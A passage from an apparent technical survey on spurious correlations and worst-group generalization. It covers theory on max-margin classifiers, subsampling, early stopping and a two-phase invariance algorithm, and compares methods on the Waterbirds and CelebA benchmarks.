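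Some of the columns that entered the denser models differed greatly between the states, which is consistent with the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association because they compared columns one at a time and did not know which ones determine income. Choosing the penalty by accuracy in California would have kept about 449 columns and given 86.2% accuracy in Texas, so they could have avoided most of the loss without any data from Texas.

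### Other norms and optimizers

The penalty in the census experiment is one of several measures of the length of w, and the choice of optimizer can also change which measure applies. Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, and the earlier analysis of optimization geometry links its limit to the largest margin under the measure used for step length. That measure is Euclidean length for gradient descent, the sum of absolute weights when the optimizer changes one coordinate at a time, and the largest absolute weight when it uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

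For the hundred-point example, minimizing each measure subject to a weighted sum of at least 1 at every training point gives these solutions:

| Measure of length | Core weight | Spurious weight | New minority points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 0 | 1 | All wrong |
| Euclidean length | 0.16 | 0.80 | All wrong |
| Largest absolute weight | 0 | 0 | No prediction (sum of 0) |

Minimizing the sum of absolute weights gives a classifier that uses only the spurious coordinate, except that it memorizes the minority points. Minimizing the largest weight gives a classifier that only memorizes, with a private weight of 1 for every point. Any weight on a shared coordinate would reduce the margin at some points, and their private weights would then have to exceed 1. These solutions depend on the scale of the private coordinates, so they do not rank the norms in general.

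Adam without its running averages updates each weight by the sign of its gradient, so the last row describes an idealized version of Adam. Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices, replaces each gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all equal. For a linear classifier with a single weight vector, this changes only the gradient's length, so Muon without momentum moves in the same direction as gradient descent at any given w. One therefore cannot tell from a linear model with one output whether equalizing the singular values favors core features in a deep network.

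## Proofs for methods that leave some training points unfitted

Losses with unequal margins still fit every training point, and they cannot cancel the spurious mean when the spurious correlation has the same sign in every environment. Wald and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model, a two-phase procedure (their Algorithm 1) can cancel it because it may get some training points wrong. Invariance is therefore attainable in the problems covered by their impossibility theorem.

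### The two-phase algorithm

The learner receives examples from two environments whose correlations, θ1 and θ2, it does not know. It splits the examples from each environment at random into two halves and proceeds as follows:

1. From the first half of each environment e, it computes w_e, the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label.
2. It considers classifiers of the form w = v1·w1 + v2·w2, where the larger of |v1| and |v2| is 1. On the second halves, the mean score ⟨w,x⟩ of the examples with label +1 must be the same in both environments.
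3. Among the classifiers that satisfy these conditions, it returns the one with the largest total y⟨w,x⟩ on the second halves.

The condition on mean scores is a form of equal opportunity, a fairness criterion. In lending, it would require qualified applicants from two demographic groups to receive the same average score.

Each average has the form w_e = μ_c + θ_e·μ_s + averaged noise. Apart from noise, the mean score of the positive examples in environment e is therefore

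(v1 + v2)·‖μ_c‖² + θ_e·(v1θ1 + v2θ2)·‖μ_s‖².

The first term is the same in both environments, so equal mean scores require

(θ1 − θ2)·(v1θ1 + v2θ2)·‖μ_s‖² = 0.

If the environments differ, v1θ1 + v2θ2 has to be zero. This makes the classifier invariant, because ⟨w,μ_s⟩ is (v1θ1 + v2θ2)·‖μ_s‖² apart from noise. Two solutions remain, v and −v, which predict opposite labels. The third step selects the one with v1 + v2 > 0, whose core weight is positive.

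The algorithm needs held-out data because w_e partly memorizes the points it averages. With n_e points in the average, the memorized noise adds about v_e·σ²d/n_e to the score of each positive point among them. For 400 and 50 points and σ² = 1/d, this is v1/400 in environment 1 and v2/50 in environment 2. The impossibility theorem keeps both squared signal lengths below 1/57,600, so equalizing the scores on these points would mainly equalize the memorized noise. This would give v1 ≈ 8·v2 and leave much of the spurious mean in place. On held-out points, the memorized noise contributes almost nothing. The second phase also chooses only two numbers, which are too few to memorize hundreds of examples.

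### Conditions for a low robust error

Proposition 2 of Wald and colleagues guarantees a robust error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, under these conditions:

- The correlations differ enough: |θ1 − θ2| > 0.1.
- The smaller environment has N_min ≥ C·log(4/δ) examples.
- The spurious signal is strong enough to detect: r_s² ≥ C·L·σ²√d/N_min.
- The core signal is strong enough: r_c² ≥ C·L·σ² times the largest of Q⁻¹(ε)·√(d/N_min), √d/N_min and r_s²/(N_min·r_c²).
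- The dimension satisfies d ≥ log(68/δ).

Here L is √log(68/δ), Q⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε, and each C is an unspecified constant.

The lower limit on the spurious signal matters because, if the signal is very weak, the mean scores in the two environments hardly differ and noise determines v1 and v2. Those two values could then nearly cancel, leaving almost no core weight.

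With σ² = 1/d, as in the impossibility theorem, the signals required by the two-phase algorithm shrink as the dimension grows. The algorithm can therefore learn an invariant classifier from signals too weak for any rule with margin γ to do so.

The gap between θ1 and θ2 affects both the core weight and the spurious weight. If θ1 = 1, the constraint gives v2 = 1 and v1 = −θ2, so the core weight v1 + v2 equals the gap, 1 − θ2. Noise in the held-out means shifts the spurious weight v1θ1 + v2θ2 away from zero by an amount proportional to 1/(θ1 − θ2). The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight therefore scales as the inverse square of the gap. The appendix version of the result, which also assumes that μ_s is longer than μ_c, has the same dependence in one of its limits on the core signal, so that limit is 100 times higher for a gap of 0.1 than for a gap of 1.

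### Why the algorithm misclassifies its own training points

For θ1 = 1, the constraint leads to these solutions when noise is negligible:

| θ2 | v1 | v2 | Core weight (v1 + v2) | Coefficients of averaged points in environment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Negative |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Positive |

At θ2 = 0.5, the algorithm finds the subtraction that cancels the spurious mean without being given either correlation. With 800 training examples from environment 1 and 100 from environment 2, it averages 400 and 50 of them in the first phase. The 400 points from environment 1 get negative coefficients, so their own noise pushes the classifier's output on them away from their labels.

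In a high enough dimension, the classifier mislabels all 400 of these points. The 450 held-out points influence only v1 and v2, so the classifier labels them about as accurately as new points. Its training error is therefore about 44%, even though its error on new data can be close to zero in every environment.

Negative coefficients arise only when θ1 and θ2 have the same sign. When θ2 = 0, the algorithm returns the average over environment 2, which can interpolate with a very small margin. When θ2 is negative, both coefficients are positive, and the classifier can again interpolate.

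Wald and colleagues also ran simulations at θ2 = 0, using the VREx penalty in the second phase. The two-phase algorithm learned robust classifiers without interpolating, probably because the simulations increased the signal so slowly with the dimension that the error on new points did not vanish.

### Subsampling in the hundred-point example

Subsampling keeps every example in the smallest group and randomly selects the same number from each other group. The model can fit the retained examples perfectly, but it does not have to fit the discarded ones. Sagawa and colleagues argue that subsampling helps because, with fewer majority points, a classifier that uses the core feature has to memorize fewer examples that the feature misclassifies.

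Suppose a subsample of the hundred-point example contains 5 majority and 5 minority points, and the core coordinate is correct on 4 of each. For core weight c and spurious weight s, the smallest squared norm is

10 − 12c + 11c² + 11s².

The minimum is at c = 0.55 and s = 0. The classifier fits all ten points, with private weights of 0.45 where the core coordinate is correct and 1.55 where it is wrong. On new data its error is 20% in both groups, while the max-margin classifier trained on all the data has an error of 100% on minority points.

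It also mislabels 18 of the 90 discarded points, so it does not interpolate the full training set. On new data with the original mix of groups, its average error is 20%, up from 5% without subsampling.

A random choice of 5 majority points includes exactly 4 with a correct core coordinate only about 42% of the time. Other choices usually give a small positive or negative spurious weight. In more than 99% of all choices, the core weight is still larger than the spurious weight, and the worst-group error remains 20%.

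### Subsampling and the tails of the data

Subsampling can also help when the core feature alone separates the training data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies a model in which all four groups have the same spherically symmetric distribution around different means. The group with label y and spurious attribute a has mean yμ + aψ, where μ is the core direction and ψ is the spurious direction, perpendicular to μ. Each majority group has n_maj training points, and each minority group has n_min.

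Their argument concerns the most extreme points, since those determine the max-margin classifier. Let M(n) be the typical largest deviation among n points in any given direction. For a unit vector w with non-negative spurious weight, the smallest values of y⟨w,x⟩ are about

majority groups: ⟨w,μ⟩ + ⟨w,ψ⟩ − M(n_maj),

minority groups: ⟨w,μ⟩ − ⟨w,ψ⟩ − M(n_min).

The margin is the smaller of these two values. If M(n_maj) exceeds M(n_min) by at least 2‖ψ‖, the majority value is smaller for every w, and the direction μ + ψ, which includes the spurious feature, gives the largest margin. If the two deviations are equal, any weight on the spurious feature reduces the margin, and the best direction is μ. Subsampling makes the deviations equal by giving every group the same number of points.

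Chaudhuri and colleagues proved versions of this argument for two and higher dimensions. They assume that the largest deviation concentrates around M(n) as n grows. Under the 2‖ψ‖ condition, apart from small error terms, the max-margin classifier converges to the direction μ + ψ, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error with high probability. If the difference between the deviations becomes negligible relative to the lengths of the means, ordinary training already converges to the invariant classifier. This happens with a uniform distribution, whose deviations cannot exceed a fixed limit. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, M(n) grows roughly as √(2·log n), so the largest deviation tends to be greater in a larger group.

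The effect can be extremely small in the Gaussian case. The core mean has to be long enough to separate the training data, which also makes errors on new data rare. With 10,000 points in each majority group, 10 in each minority group and δ = 1%, the Gaussian example has a core mean of length 6.4 and a spurious mean no longer than about 1.3. The classifiers in the directions μ + ψ and μ then both have worst-group errors below one in a billion. This example cannot explain the much larger gains that researchers have measured on photographs.

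The theorems do not bound any drop in average accuracy. In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, balancing the groups lowered average accuracy from 95% to 91% on CelebA but raised it from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds. The effect depends on the dataset and on the mix of groups in the test set.

### Whether discarding majority examples wastes information

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) asked whether another method could make better use of the majority examples. Their input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the learner knows which group each training example belongs to. The test examples are split equally between the two groups. Chatterji et al. measure excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's test error exceeds the lowest possible error.

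In one version of the problem, the groups are the two classes, and the density of inputs in each class changes gradually, differing by at most |x − x′| between points x and x′. The analysed method balances the classes, then divides the interval into K equal bins and predicts the more common label in each, leaving the points with the less common label unfitted.

With K bins, each bin holds about n_min/K points, so the estimated label frequencies are off by roughly √(K/n_min). The true frequencies also vary by about 1/K within each bin. The two errors balance at K = n_min^(1/3), which gives an excess risk of at most C/n_min^(1/3).

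Chatterji and colleagues also proved that every method has an excess risk of at least 1/(600·n_min^(1/3)) on some problem of this kind, regardless of the number of majority examples. Even with unlimited majority examples, a learner would know only how common the majority class is at each x, and would still have to compare this with how common the minority class is there. Subsampling is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. Halving the guaranteed excess risk takes eight times as many minority examples.

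In the other version, the two groups have different distributions of x, but the probability of each label at a given x is the same. The lower bound becomes

1 / (200·((2 − overlap)·n_min + overlap·n_maj)^(1/3)),

where the overlap is 0 if the groups share no inputs and 1 if their input distributions are identical. With 100 majority examples per minority example, the minority sample largely determines this bound if the overlap is well below 1%. At an overlap of 50%, the lower bound is about 3.7 times smaller than 1/(200·n_min^(1/3)), while the guarantee for subsampling does not improve. Another method might then benefit from the majority examples that subsampling discards.

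The lower bounds have constants too small to be informative about actual error rates. With 1,000 minority examples, the first bound shows only that the excess risk is at least 0.017%. Chatterji and colleagues therefore tested the predicted trend with neural networks that distinguish cats from dogs, starting from 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog photographs raised test accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cat photographs had little effect or reduced it.

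The theorems do not cover the spurious feature in the Gaussian model, where the same input can have very different label probabilities at θ = 1 and θ = −1. The version with different input distributions assumes this does not happen. The results also concern the worst case over all gradually changing distributions, so a method that uses additional structure, such as a linear relation, could do better. They do not bound average accuracy on data with the original mix of groups.

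### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps all the data but ends gradient descent before the classifier fits every point. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) analyses early stopping for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and noise covariance Σ. Each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. The best classifier is w* = Σ⁻¹μ, and training stops when ‖w‖ first reaches 4‖w*‖.

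The guarantee depends on how quickly the noise variances decrease from one direction to the next. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−2a), with a > 1/2, the excess error is of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)). Buna and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. By contrast, when d is about n·log n, every interpolating linear classifier has excess error of at least order 1/log n.

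For a = 1, early stopping needs about 32 times as many examples to reduce the excess error tenfold. A rule whose error fell only as 1/log n would need n¹⁰ examples instead of n for the same reduction. In their simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% wrong labels, the excess error first fell and then rose as gradient descent approached interpolation.

In a related result, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that if the labels follow a logistic model, the excess error of early-stopped gradient descent tends to zero as the sample grows. In both works, the stopping time depends on information about the true distribution that a learner does not have.

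Both guarantees are for new data from the training distribution, where using the spurious feature can help a classifier. For example, in the Gaussian model at θ = 1, w* is proportional to μ_c + μ_s, and this classifier can fail badly when the correlation between the spurious feature and the label reverses.

Early stopping can help if reweighting first removes the correlation from the loss. In the hundred-point example, the first step of ordinary gradient descent from zero gives core and spurious weights in the ratio 60 to 90, so the classifier gets every new minority point wrong. If each minority point counts 19 times in the loss, the ratio becomes 114 to 0. The classifier then has 20% error in both groups and leaves 20 training points unfitted. Continued training would eventually produce the max-margin classifier again.

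### Strong L2 regularization

A very strong L2 penalty has almost the same effect as stopping after the first gradient step, because as the penalty grows, the minimizing w shrinks toward zero and its direction approaches that of the first step. In the reweighted hundred-point example, the strongly penalized classifier therefore also has 20% error in both groups. Sagawa and colleagues found experimentally that combining reweighting with stronger regularization lowered worst-group error in overparameterized networks but raised average error. They did not prove a general result.

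Without reweighting, regularization can make the problem worse. In the regression model of Bombari and Mondelli with paired coordinates of correlation α, ridge regression gives each spurious coordinate a weight of

ατ / (1 + τ − α²)

relative to its core partner, where τ is the effective penalty. For α = 0.9, this ratio is 0.63 at τ = 0.44 and 0.88 at τ = 10. The ratio keeps rising even where their measure of spurious dependence falls, and a classifier's predicted labels depend only on the relative sizes of its weights.

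### What each method needs to know

The methods differ in the information they require about the training examples:

| Method | Information about each example | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase algorithm | Environment | Correlations that differ between environments |
| Subsampling | Group | Enough examples in the smallest group |
| Early stopping alone | None | A suitable stopping time and test data from the training distribution |
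| Early stopping or strong L2 penalty with reweighting | Group | A suitable stopping time or penalty |

The two-phase algorithm does not require labels showing which examples break the spurious correlation. For an X-ray, the hospital's name could be enough to identify the environment, even if nobody has recorded the misleading mark on the image. But the guarantee assumes that the hospitals differ only in the strength of one spurious correlation.

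The algorithm can also cancel a correlation that has the same sign in both environments, which subsampling or reweighting the environments cannot do. But for θ = (1, 0.5), the subtraction removes half of the core mean while keeping nearly all the noise from environment 2. With 400 and 50 averaged points, the core signal-to-noise ratio is only about half what it would be at θ2 = 0.

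## Experiments with image classifiers

The theorems about separators assume linear classifiers and artificial data. To test whether image networks behave the same way, researchers have mostly used Waterbirds and CelebA, two datasets in which every photograph is labeled with a spurious attribute.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. The label is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious attribute is whether the background is water or land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label in these experiments is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is the person's recorded gender.

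Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the number of training photographs in each group:

| Waterbirds group | Photographs | CelebA group | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
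| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

They print the Waterbirds labels the wrong way round, but Sagawa and colleagues confirm that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

The background agrees with the label in 95% of the Waterbirds training set, the same share as in the hundred-point example. CelebA is less like that example. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that labelled every woman blond and every man not blond would be wrong on 45% of the photographs, while one that labelled nobody blond would be wrong on 15%. A high error on blond men can therefore arise partly because blond hair is rare in the whole dataset. The terms majority and minority also fit CelebA poorly, because the largest group, women without blond hair, goes against the correlation between gender and hair color.

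Each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, which makes the error in the rare groups easier to estimate. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate average error.

### Model size with reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of a classifier while reweighting the loss by group. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10, a ten-layer image network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a model with 1 to 10,000 random features on the output of a fixed ResNet-18. This network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

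On both datasets, the model with the lowest worst-group test error was too small to interpolate:

| Dataset | Best model | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of interpolating models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | Rises to over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew. The interpolating models had their highest test errors on blond men and on waterbirds on land, although they classified every training photograph in those groups correctly.

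Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size, about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, reweighting therefore greatly helped small models but made little difference for models large enough to interpolate. The theorem on reweighting predicts this for a linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data.

Nobody can remove the spurious feature from a photograph without changing other things, so these experiments do not prove that it causes the rise in error. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether it does in a simulation with 3,000 training points and 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When they replaced the spurious coordinates with noise centered on zero, a large model had the lowest error. Increasing model size also did not increase error when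 the four groups had equal numbers of training points.

### Subsampling and other ways of balancing groups

Sagawa and colleagues subsampled CelebA to 1,387 photographs per group, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but both were higher than the 4.6% from ordinary training on the full dataset. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors.

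Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-50, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. They tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of L2 regularization, for each method and dataset. They ran each combination five times. Converted from accuracies, the worst-group errors were:

| Method | Group labels used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
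| Ordinary training | No | 20.3% | 14.5% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 15.7% | 12.4% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 13.1% | 12.9% |

The 2020 result for subsampling on CelebA thus held up in a different network. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points, so the table does not reliably rank the three methods that train with group labels. Subsampling was much faster, however, with a median time per epoch, or pass through its training data, of 5 minutes, against 39 for group DRO. These medians include two text datasets.

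Ordinary training performed far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Every method in the table therefore used some group labels, and none had to fit the training data perfectly.

### Regularization and early stopping

*Distributionally robust neural networks for group shifts*, an earlier paper by Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang, had already shown the need for regularization. Sagawa and colleagues recount that reweighting and group DRO improved worst-group error in strongly regularized networks but did not help standard networks that could reach zero training error.

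Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each method depended on regularization by considering only runs with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and the two text datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting by group and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. It also fell by 9.4 points for ordinary training, so most of the loss was not specific to reweighting or group DRO.

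The settings of the best Waterbirds runs differed accordingly. The reweighted network stopped after 3 epochs and the group DRO network after 6, both with a strong L2 penalty. The subsampled network trained for 175 epochs with a penalty a hundred times weaker.

Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Their reweighting draws photographs at random, with replacement, so that each group appears equally often. If an epoch on Waterbirds consists of 4,795 draws, three epochs include about 3,600 draws from each group. By their formula, the network has by then seen about 64% of the landbirds on land, and each waterbird on land about 64 times.

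To measure the effect of L2 regularization alone, Sagawa and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10,000 random features with penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100. With reweighting, worst-group error was lowest when a strong penalty kept the classifier from fitting the training data perfectly. Ordinary training did poorly at every penalty, and subsampling did well at most of them.

A strong penalty did not always remove the disadvantage of large models. With a coefficient of 0.1, larger reweighted models did better on Waterbirds, but on CelebA a model too small to fit the training data perfectly still had the lowest worst-group error.

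### A fairness penalty on Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether a penalty for unequal treatment still works when a model fits its training data perfectly. They treated the background as the sensitive attribute and measured the gap in false negative rates between land and water backgrounds. The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that a classifier labels negative. Like Sagawa and colleagues, they trained linear classifiers on random features from a fixed ResNet-18.

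The baseline minimized the ordinary loss plus MinDiff, a penalty on differences between the model's outputs for the two backgrounds. The penalty reduced the gap when the model had few random features. With about 1,000 or more features, the classifier could fit the whole training set, and the penalty no longer helped. One would expect this if the classifier can equalize its outputs on the training photographs by memorizing them.

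In the two-phase method, Wald and colleagues first trained one classifier on the photographs with land backgrounds and another on those with water backgrounds. They then combined the two outputs using only two new weights, and applied the penalty in this second phase. The penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% at all model sizes, meaning that a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8.

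The algorithm in their proof holds out data for the second phase, but in the experiment they used the full training set in both phases to keep enough examples for estimating the gap. Memorization in the first phase may therefore have hidden part of the gap, which could partly explain the modest reduction. A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee a lower worst-group error, because the gap shrinks if the classifier gets worse on the easier background.

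### Do larger models do worse?

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, which seems to contradict the conclusion of Sagawa and colleagues. They varied the depth and width of several types of network, including ResNets from 18 to 152 layers, and used both pretrained and randomly initialized weights. They trained each network until its average training accuracy was at or near 100%.

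Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group errors on Waterbirds. They report a decrease of about 18% from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, but don't make clear whether this is relative or in percentage points. On CelebA, the size of a pretrained network made little difference. When they trained networks from random weights, size made little difference on either dataset.

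Reweighting explains much of the disagreement. Pham and colleagues used only ordinary training, and Sagawa and colleagues also found a high worst-group error at every model size with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found the large increase with size when they reweighted the groups, because larger models lost the benefit of reweighting.

Most of the networks that Pham and colleagues compared could already fit the training set, so the comparison gives little evidence about what happens when a model first becomes large enough to do so. They did include smaller models when they repeated the random-features experiment on Waterbirds without reweighting. Worst-group error fell as they added features and then stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 features, with no sign of the increase that Sagawa and colleagues saw with reweighting.

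Pretraining most likely explains the improvement on Waterbirds. A pretrained ResNet-152 has more parameters than a pretrained ResNet-18, but it has also learned different features. Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed, increased only the number of random combinations of them, and saw no similar improvement. Pham and colleagues saw no improvement without pretraining. These results suggest that better features help the worst group more than extra parameters do, but the flat results on CelebA show that a larger pretrained network doesn't always have features that help.

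Model selection probably explains little of the trend. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for all the networks in a series and averaged the error over the last ten epochs, so they did not use group labels to choose a favorable stopping time.

Neither team varied the size of a pretrained network while reweighting the groups and training until the network interpolated. That experiment would show whether better features can compensate for the loss of reweighting's effect. The results of Pham and colleagues support choosing a larger pretrained network when group labels are unavailable. When labels are available, Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO, for which they quote a worst-group error of 15.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.5% for their own ordinary training.

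### Memorization-aware training

Reweighting and subsampling by group require someone to record the spurious attribute. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, proposed a method that instead identifies difficult examples from a model's errors on data it was not trained on.

In a linear simulation by Bayat and colleagues, a classifier trained in the ordinary way shifted from the spurious feature to the core one only when it could not memorize the minority points. They conclude that spurious correlations are most harmful when combined with memorization.

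Their method, memorization-aware training (MAT), has three steps:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, using an earlier procedure called Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) that encourages them to rely on spurious features. Use each network to predict the labels of the half it has not seen.
2. Adjust these held-out predictions so that they better match how often each label is actually correct.
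3. Train a new network after adding the logarithm of each class's adjusted probability to its output for that class.

With two classes, the third step adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the output in favor of the correct label, where p is the held-out probability of that label. For a cow on grass with p = 0.9, this adds 2.2, so the loss is already low and using the grass would reduce the new network's loss only slightly. For a cow on sand with p = 0.1, it subtracts 2.2, which the network has to overcome using features other than the background.

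This shift acts like the offset ι in the VS loss, except that it can differ for every example. In a linear model with separable data, a fixed offset does not change the classifier that training converges to. The benefit of MAT may therefore depend on when training ends. Bayat and colleagues use early stopping, so their scores do not show that MAT would work equally well in a network trained far past zero training error.

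They compared the method with earlier ones on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The image results, converted to worst-group errors, include:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 13.5% | 11.7% |
| MAT | Validation | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| MAT | None | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| XRM, as originally published | None | 11.9% | 10.9% |
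| Ordinary training | None | 33.6% | 45.7% |

When Bayat and colleagues had no group labels for validation, they inferred groups from mistakes in held-out predictions and used worst-group accuracy on these inferred groups to decide when to stop training. They used the true groups only to measure test error. In this setting, MAT had a lower worst-group error than group DRO on both image datasets.

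The small difference between MAT and XRM suggests that much of the improvement comes from using held-out mistakes to find the minority examples. On CelebA the difference is 0.8 points, less than the reported uncertainty of either score. On Waterbirds, two earlier methods that also used group labels only for validation did better than MAT, with errors of about 9.5%.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image. A generative classifier instead learns the probability of the image given each label, and predicts the label that makes the image most probable, after adjusting for how common each label is. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests whether generative classifiers rely less on spurious features than ordinary classifiers do.

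The experiments on photographs used diffusion models, which learn to remove artificial noise from images. To classify a photograph, the method added random noise to it many times, used the model to predict the noise under each label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. An ordinary classifier can reach a low loss on most training examples by using the background alone. A diffusion model also has to account for the animal or the face, because these are part of the image.

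Li and colleagues trained the classifiers from random weights and used no group labels, either in training or in model selection. They selected models by accuracy on validation data from the training distribution, with equal weight on each class. On the photographs, they compared the diffusion model with ResNets of 50 to 152 layers. The errors were:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
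|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.8% | 49.5% |
| Class balancing | 68.4% | 31.1% |
| Generative classifier | 20.6% | 30.6% |

The improvement on Waterbirds was large, but on CelebA the generative classifier was only half a point better than an ordinary network trained with balanced classes. Class balancing didn't help on Waterbirds but reduced worst-group error on CelebA by more than a third, which supports the view that the rarity of blond hair causes much of the difficulty on CelebA.

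Li and colleagues also tested classifiers on tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. The generative classifier had an error of 9.2%, compared with 21.7% for ordinary training. This test does not require identifying the spurious features in advance, but it covers only one new hospital.

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, about 15 times as many as the smallest ResNet in the comparison. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably does not explain the result. On the hospital slides, a larger generative classifier had a higher error than a smaller one at the new hospital.

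Pretraining may explain a substantial part of the diffusion model's advantage on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues trained the model from scratch, but on compressed images from a pretrained encoder. When they replaced the encoder with a simple linear compression learned from the training set, the worst-group error on Waterbirds rose from 20.6% to 38.3%. The linear version did better on two of the three datasets they tested, so they conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect across datasets.

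The comparison does not test whether a generative classifier that fits its training data perfectly would remain robust. Li and colleagues selected checkpoints by validation accuracy, and on Waterbirds classification accuracy fell when the diffusion model began to overfit. The generative classifier's training objective also differs from an ordinary classifier's, because labelling every training photograph correctly does not minimize it.

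Their linear simulations indicate that the approach can fail when the core feature varies too much. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class. The spurious feature agreed with the label on 90% of the examples. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When they increased the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both on average and in the minority groups.

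A generative classifier thus seems to rely more on features that predict the label consistently, whether or not they are core. In the hundred-point example, the spurious coordinate predicts the label correctly more often than the core one, so this tendency would probably not help.

Speed is another limitation. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Li and colleagues used 100 noise samples for each of the two labels, so classifying one photograph took 200 runs of the network. They say classification currently takes too much computation to be practical.

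### Why scores are hard to compare across experiments

Even for ordinary training, the reported worst-group error on Waterbirds ranges from 14.5% to 67.8%:

| Experiment | Model or selection method | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-50, chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 14.5% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Chosen with group labels for validation | 27.4% |
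| Bayat and colleagues | Chosen without group labels | 33.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Linear classifier on fixed pretrained features | About 44% |
| Pham and colleagues | Trained to convergence, average of the last ten epochs | 60.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Trained from scratch, chosen by class-balanced validation accuracy | 67.8% |

This 53-point range is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in most individual comparisons. It comes partly from pretraining and network design, and partly from the choice of settings and stopping time. The 20.6% error of a generative classifier trained from scratch is therefore not directly comparable to the 10.9% error of subsampling with a pretrained network and group labels.

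Group labels can matter more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 for subsampling, averaged over their four datasets. When they used group labels for selection, the best training method beat ordinary training by only 7 points. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still need them for model selection to achieve its published score.

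Both image datasets also have only one recorded spurious attribute, with two values. A low worst-group error on Waterbirds means a classifier is accurate for both types of bird on both types of background. It could still misclassify birds on a beach or in a desert, or rely on another spurious feature that has the same relation to the label in the training and test sets.

Subsampling reached its 10.9% on Waterbirds with only 224 training photographs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

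## Experiments on what trained networks have already learned

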